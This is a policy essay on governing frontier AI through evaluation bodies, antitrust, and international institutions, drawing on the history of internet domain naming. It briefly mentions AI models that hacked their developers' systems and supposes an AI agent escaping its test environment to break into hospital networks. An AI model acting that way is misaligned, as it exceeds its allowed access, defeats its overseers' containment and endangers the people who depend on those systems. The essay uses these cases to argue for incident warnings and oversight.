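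Accounting also shows the limits of standards. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest auditors, approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001. The United States had detailed accounting standards, but Enron paid its auditor. Congress responded the next year by creating a public board to inspect auditors.

Other critics reject self-regulation more completely. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued in response to the accord that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the risks, CP24 reported. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was skeptical of relying so heavily on self-policing when the companies had just disclosed hacking by their own models. ICANN is a poor counterexample for the companies to cite, because it regulated itself fairly well on routine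 work, where it had little reason to do otherwise, but much less well when a large registry wanted something.

### The antitrust suit

Antitrust law may forbid AI developers from agreeing on safety rules, because they are competitors. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, "Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown", September 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

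Eleven days after the suit, Trump announced the accord and predicted that the companies were "really going to be policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. His approval may not protect them, because the accord is voluntary. NSI won immunity for refusing new domain endings because its agreement and government policy had required it to refuse. Separate audits of each company carry little risk, since they don't require competitors to agree on anything they sell. A joint decision to delay new models is much closer to what the plaintiffs allege. If Hassabis's body coordinated a slowdown, it would therefore be safer if a public agency ordered the slowdown.

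A general antitrust exemption would solve the companies' problem, but it would also remove one of the few deterrents to a body funded by large developers writing tests that only large developers can afford to pass. NTIA refused to give ICANN immunity in 1998 after commenters made a similar argument. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November 2026 also opposed a formal exemption, although they welcomed guidance from regulators.

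### A backstop that works

An evaluation body needs a public authority to get it access when a developer refuses and to act when a developer ignores a serious finding, because it cannot do either itself. NTIA's role suggests that such power can be useful even if officials rarely use it. NTIA never refused a change to the root, but ICANN knew that NTIA could give the IANA contract to someone else.

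Gadinis's worry about presidential control still applies, because the SEC would supervise a FINRA-style body and the president could direct the SEC. Congress could reduce the danger by defining the supervising agency's powers narrowly in a statute. The statute might let an agency compel access, order a new test or withdraw the body's recognition, but not change a test result. A developer could appeal to a court, which would also protect it from orders like the June directive.

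State law can also serve as a backstop, alongside federal law. In the dispute over .org, California's attorney general had more power over ICANN than any other outsider, including federal officials. A federal AI law could remove this protection by overriding state law, as a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have done. Partly for that reason, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubts that the bill was clearly better than passing nothing.

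Replacing a failed evaluator should be easier than replacing NSI was. The .com domain can have only one registry, but two organizations can test the same model, and each can find what the other missed. A government could require at least two evaluators for the most capable models and make them keep their methods and results in a form that a successor could use. This would cost more, stretch the small supply of qualified staff, and give more people access to secrets, but officials could drop a bad evaluator without being left with none.

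## What does the history imply for international AI institutions?

A national evaluation body has no right to enter a laboratory in another country, however strong its legal backing at home. Models cross borders, so a country that tests its own developers carefully can still be harmed by a foreign model that was not properly tested. Governments and the United Nations proposed several plans to close this gap in 2026, but none has so far created an international body that can inspect a model or stop its release.

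### What exists at the end of 2026

The UN has set up two AI bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who collect evidence for policymakers. In June it warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", either on its own or through malicious users, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to every country and first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7. Companies, researchers and civil society groups attended alongside governments, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026).

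The next conference is in May 2027, and The Stack notes that the UN has very little power to enforce anything that comes out of it. The Dialogue therefore looks a lot like the Internet Governance Forum. In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had proposed a more ambitious result, a roadmap that included a common framework for testing frontier models.

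National testing institutes, including the British and American ones, cooperate through a network that began in 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare methods but can't give orders to developers or to one another.

Two groups of governments went further in the autumn. On September 21 the leaders of Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Leaders or ministers from 20 countries signed at the launch, along with the president of the European Commission. The number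 of countries had grown to 26 four days later, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), and to more than 30 by mid-October.

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the second group on November 9. The signatories of his Paris Call promised to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to build systems for sharing alerts. Developers promised to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). This promise is useful because many licensing proposals don't cover internal use. But developers agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them a lot of discretion. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the declaration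 contains no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA considers it too weak.

On November 23, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He wants shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, and help for countries that can't afford to put these into practice. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to win member states' votes for the framework.

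### Where Washington and Beijing stand

Neither the United States nor China had signed either call when it was published, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris discussions. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralized international control of AI. The administration has since preferred its voluntary accord with American companies, which The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as mainly self-regulation.

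*The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) quotes Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, who takes President Trump to be saying that only beating China matters. Støre is a critic, but the American position also has a more ordinary explanation. Most leading developers are American, so an international inspectorate would spend much of its time examining American secrets.

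China has founded its own organization, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On July 16, 29 countries signed the agreement to create it in Shanghai, and eight more joined soon afterward. President Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). A council makes WAICO's decisions, and a secretariat carries them out. The organization's first priorities are training, joint research, and matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it.

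Observers disagree about how WAICO relates to the UN. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) calls it a push to shape governance outside the UN system. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) stresses that WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter, and Guterres attended the signing. Both descriptions are accurate, because WAICO is a separate organization that has promised to support the UN. It is less clear whether members will have a real say in WAICO's standards or simply adopt Chinese-led ones, a question that SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* leaves open.

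### What scholars expected

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) argued that a single international organization for AI could be more efficient and carry more political weight, but could also be slow and brittle, and that strict rules might keep states from joining. They thought locking in a bad structure could be worse than having many separate bodies, and expected AI governance to stay fragmented for the time being.

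The claim about fragmentation was right. ICANN's history also supports the concern about lock-in, since Verisign's right to renew the .com contract has outlasted every later change in how ICANN governs itself.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) starts with the jobs that need doing and describes four institutions that could do them. One would build scientific consensus, another would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a third would spread access to the technology, and the fourth would bring researchers together to work on safety.

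Three years later, the UN panel does the first job. WAICO has taken on part of the third, for which Guterres has also proposed a global fund. The network of institutes does a little of the fourth by comparing tests, which is much less ambitious than a joint research project. No international body monitors compliance. Governments have made the most progress on the jobs that don't require developers to give anything up.

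### A treaty body with powers to verify

The institution proposed in the Finland and Norway call would do the missing job. Its members might agree on a threshold, such as a model's ability to break into well-defended networks without human help. A developer or national institute would report any model that crossed it, inspectors would repeat the tests, and governments would meet to decide what to do. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a similar "technology stability" body that would help set norms and constraints.

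Guterres argues for putting the UN in charge because power is moving from states to a few companies and only the UN represents the whole world, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He said that 111 of the countries at the Dialogue had never taken part in a discussion on AI. Their participation gives the UN a stronger claim to speak for the world than ICANN had in 1998, when it could not show that the consensus it relied on existed.

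The International Ad Hoc Committee's 1997 plan had many signatories, but it failed without US consent. An AI treaty without the United States and China would have the same weakness, because broad participation alone would not give inspectors access to the data centers and models they need to examine.

Today's signatories have more to bargain with than those of 1997, who had nothing that NSI needed. They are large markets for AI, and one of them, the Netherlands, is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Macron argued in his message to the Barbados summit that developers should have to accept the Paris Call's principles before they can sell in a market. The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, wants it to be a condition of sale that each buyer can cut off a model in an emergency.

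A developer could easily give up sales in Barbados, but not in thirty countries at once, including Germany, Canada and Spain. The harder problem is making those governments' threat to exclude a developer credible, because their own hospitals, banks and software companies would lose the best models while competitors elsewhere kept them. Officials who wanted to discipline NSI were in much the same position, because they had nobody ready to replace it. The threat would be more convincing if the coalition had a good alternative supplier, or if it began with conditions that a developer would accept rather than leave the market.

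### A network of connected institutes

Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, supports the testing requirements in the Finland and Norway call but has doubts about the new institution. He thinks governments first need many more places that can examine a model and challenge its developer, because otherwise they will depend on AI companies for the evidence needed to regulate those companies.

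Komaitis's best example is computer security. In 1988 a self-copying program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet, and the response was uncoordinated. Different countries and industries then set up their own response teams. In 1990 some of these teams formed FIRST, a forum for exchanging information, and no central authority took over their work. He proposes connecting AI institutes in a similar way, with common test standards, secure ways to share sensitive findings, accreditation, and controlled access to models.

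The transfer of the IANA functions gives some support to his view, because the address and protocol organizations, which already governed themselves, finished their plans well before anyone could agree on a plan for names.

Komaitis describes the internet as a system without a single center, but that description fits the root of the domain name system less well. NTIA had to approve every change to the root zone until 2016, and one telephone call from Washington was enough to make Postel undo his redirection of the root servers.

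An AI network could have the same problem, because the institutes that see models before release depend on a few developers and their home governments. A FIRST team can investigate an attack on its own network without permission, but an institute in Nairobi needs permission to test an unreleased American model, and comparable methods won't help if it is refused. Komaitis concedes that AI is far more concentrated than the internet was, but asking for access doesn't ensure that an institute gets it.

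The network is most useful for models already on the market. Researchers anywhere can check how a model handles local languages, for example, and the UN panel has found that models perform worse and can be less safe in many of them. Poorer countries would need funding for this work, and it would have to cover more than one expense. ICANN's discount on application fees brought in very few African applicants, presumably because running a registry costs so much more than applying for one. The summit in Barbados discussed shared regional pools of processors, but a country that gets processors and can't pay skilled evaluators would probably still be unable to take part.

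### A UN list of tested models

Accascina's *Who Checks the Models?* proposes that the UN lead a testing system modeled on the World Health Organization's prequalification of medicines. A drug company applies voluntarily, submits its data and lets inspectors into its factories. If the product passes, the WHO adds it to a list that UN agencies and many governments use when they buy medicines. For AI, independent testers would examine models, and governments would favor those that passed.

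Accascina reasons that a model built in California or Beijing can be in use in Lima or Dhaka within minutes, while only a few countries and companies can examine it. He also doubts that an examiner can be independent when the developer controls access to the model.

This plan doesn't require a treaty or the consent of the US and Chinese governments. A developer would apply because it wanted the sales, much as companies sought ICANN's accreditation in 1999 because they could not sell .com names without it. If a developer has published its model's weights, the testers could test the model without its permission.

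The medicines list has force because international donors buy huge quantities of drugs for countries without strong regulators. A UN list of AI models would be weaker because no comparable buyer of AI exists. The American and Chinese governments, probably the most valuable customers for their own developers, would have little reason to follow it. Guterres's proposed fund could become such a buyer if it paid only for listed models, but it would need to be large.

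Developers also often update a model after it passes, whereas a pill's ingredients stay the same unless the manufacturer changes its process. The UN would have to test each important update, or its list would include models that have changed since it tested them. A list for government buyers would also miss models that companies use only internally, and some of the most serious incidents might start with those models.

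### One country's body, opened by stages

In the last design, which is the closest to the history of the DNS, one country builds an oversight body, gets it working, and then gives others a share in it. Sam Altman's 2024 call for a US-led coalition resembles this approach, and Hassabis's proposed standards body could be a starting point. The design is attractive because the United States can pass a law requiring its own developers to give evaluators access. WAICO is also one country's project, but it was open to other members from the start and has begun with cooperation rather than inspection.

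US supervision of ICANN kept the root stable but lost acceptance abroad as other countries came to depend on the internet. Even when the United States agreed to give up that role, it ruled out any intergovernmental successor. Countries that join an American AI body as junior partners should expect the United States to want the same control over any final transfer of authority.

Other countries could ask for the founding law to include a schedule for expanding their role. Foreign evaluators might observe tests in the first year, and in the second they would help choose them. By the fourth year, they would vote on standards and help appoint the body's leaders.

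A schedule alone would be weak protection. The White Paper set a deadline, but officials kept extending the government's role past it. In 2016, the contract would expire unless someone acted, so doing nothing would end that role. A founding law could do the same by ending one country's control on a fixed date unless most of the other members voted to extend it.

Such a law would be hard to get through Congress, which twice barred NTIA from spending money to give up a much less important power. Foreign evaluators would also see secrets that the US government considers vital to national security. The body could begin with close allies, who already share intelligence with the United States, but then it would look even more like an American alliance to everyone else.

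| Design | Whose consent it needs | What it could do first | Closest precedent in internet naming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty body | States with frontier developers | Set standards for its members | The 1997 plan, which failed without US consent |
| Network of institutes | Developers, for unreleased models | Compare tests and share incident reports | The address and protocol organizations |
| UN list | Developers that want the sales | Test models already on sale | Accreditation of .com registrars |
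| One country's body | The host country | Test models before release at home | US supervision of ICANN |

### Can AI wait eighteen years?

If a delay as long as the one over ICANN started today, it would last until 2044, and ChatGPT is only four years old. Guterres's one-year deadline better suits the speed of the technology, but it is very short for the UN. The World Summit on the Information Society took two meetings, two years apart, to agree on little more than a definition and a forum.

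The DNS root kept working throughout the long argument over who should supervise it, so the delay did little harm to users. AI could probably tolerate a slow handover too, if a competent body were already testing the most capable models and could act on the results. A long wait before anyone has that power would be unsafe. At present, much of this oversight depends on voluntary agreements.

A strong argument for starting with national bodies is that a legislature can give them access to domestic developers without waiting for a treaty. But that doesn't justify postponing the question of who else gets a say, because a government that feels shut out of an American AI body can use Chinese models, join WAICO, or support its own developers.

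### Two rivals instead of one holder

In the naming dispute, only the United States held power. Once it agreed in 2014 to give up its role, the drafters could finish the transfer plan in two years, even though other governments were unhappy with parts of it. AI oversight needs the consent of both the United States and China. If only one of them accepted inspections or a pause, its developers would be held back while the other's carried on, so each has a reason to refuse until the other agrees. Guterres says the capacity to turn AI into a weapon is concentrated in two countries and a few companies, which makes this problem most severe for weaponized AI, the greatest danger.

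The rivalry between two AI powers also makes it less likely that one country's oversight body will become a global one. Other governments disliked American control of the internet's root, but they had no alternative nearly as useful, so they stayed and pressed for changes. An AI body led by either power may attract only that power's allies.

Smaller countries could gain something from the rivalry. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa have joined WAICO and also signed the Finland and Norway call. A country that belongs to both camps can ask each for training, computing power or a vote. Governments unhappy with ICANN in 2000 could not do this. Cihon and colleagues recognized that this kind of shopping between institutions can help as well as harm. It would do harm if developers also submitted their models to whichever body had the easiest tests.

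The history of internet naming suggests that the United States and China should look for issues on which each does better when the other cooperates, as with the single root. Limits on AI capability don't meet that condition, because each side gains by breaking them while the other complies. Warnings about accidents come closer. If an American AI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Chinese hospital networks, both governments would want it contained, and a quick warning could keep Beijing from mistaking it for an attack.

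Even a warning can reveal what a model is able to do, so the sender could limit it to the systems affected, the time of the break-in and the steps needed to stop it, without describing the model. Neither side would have to let an inspector into a laboratory, and the recipient could check much of the warning by examining its own computers.
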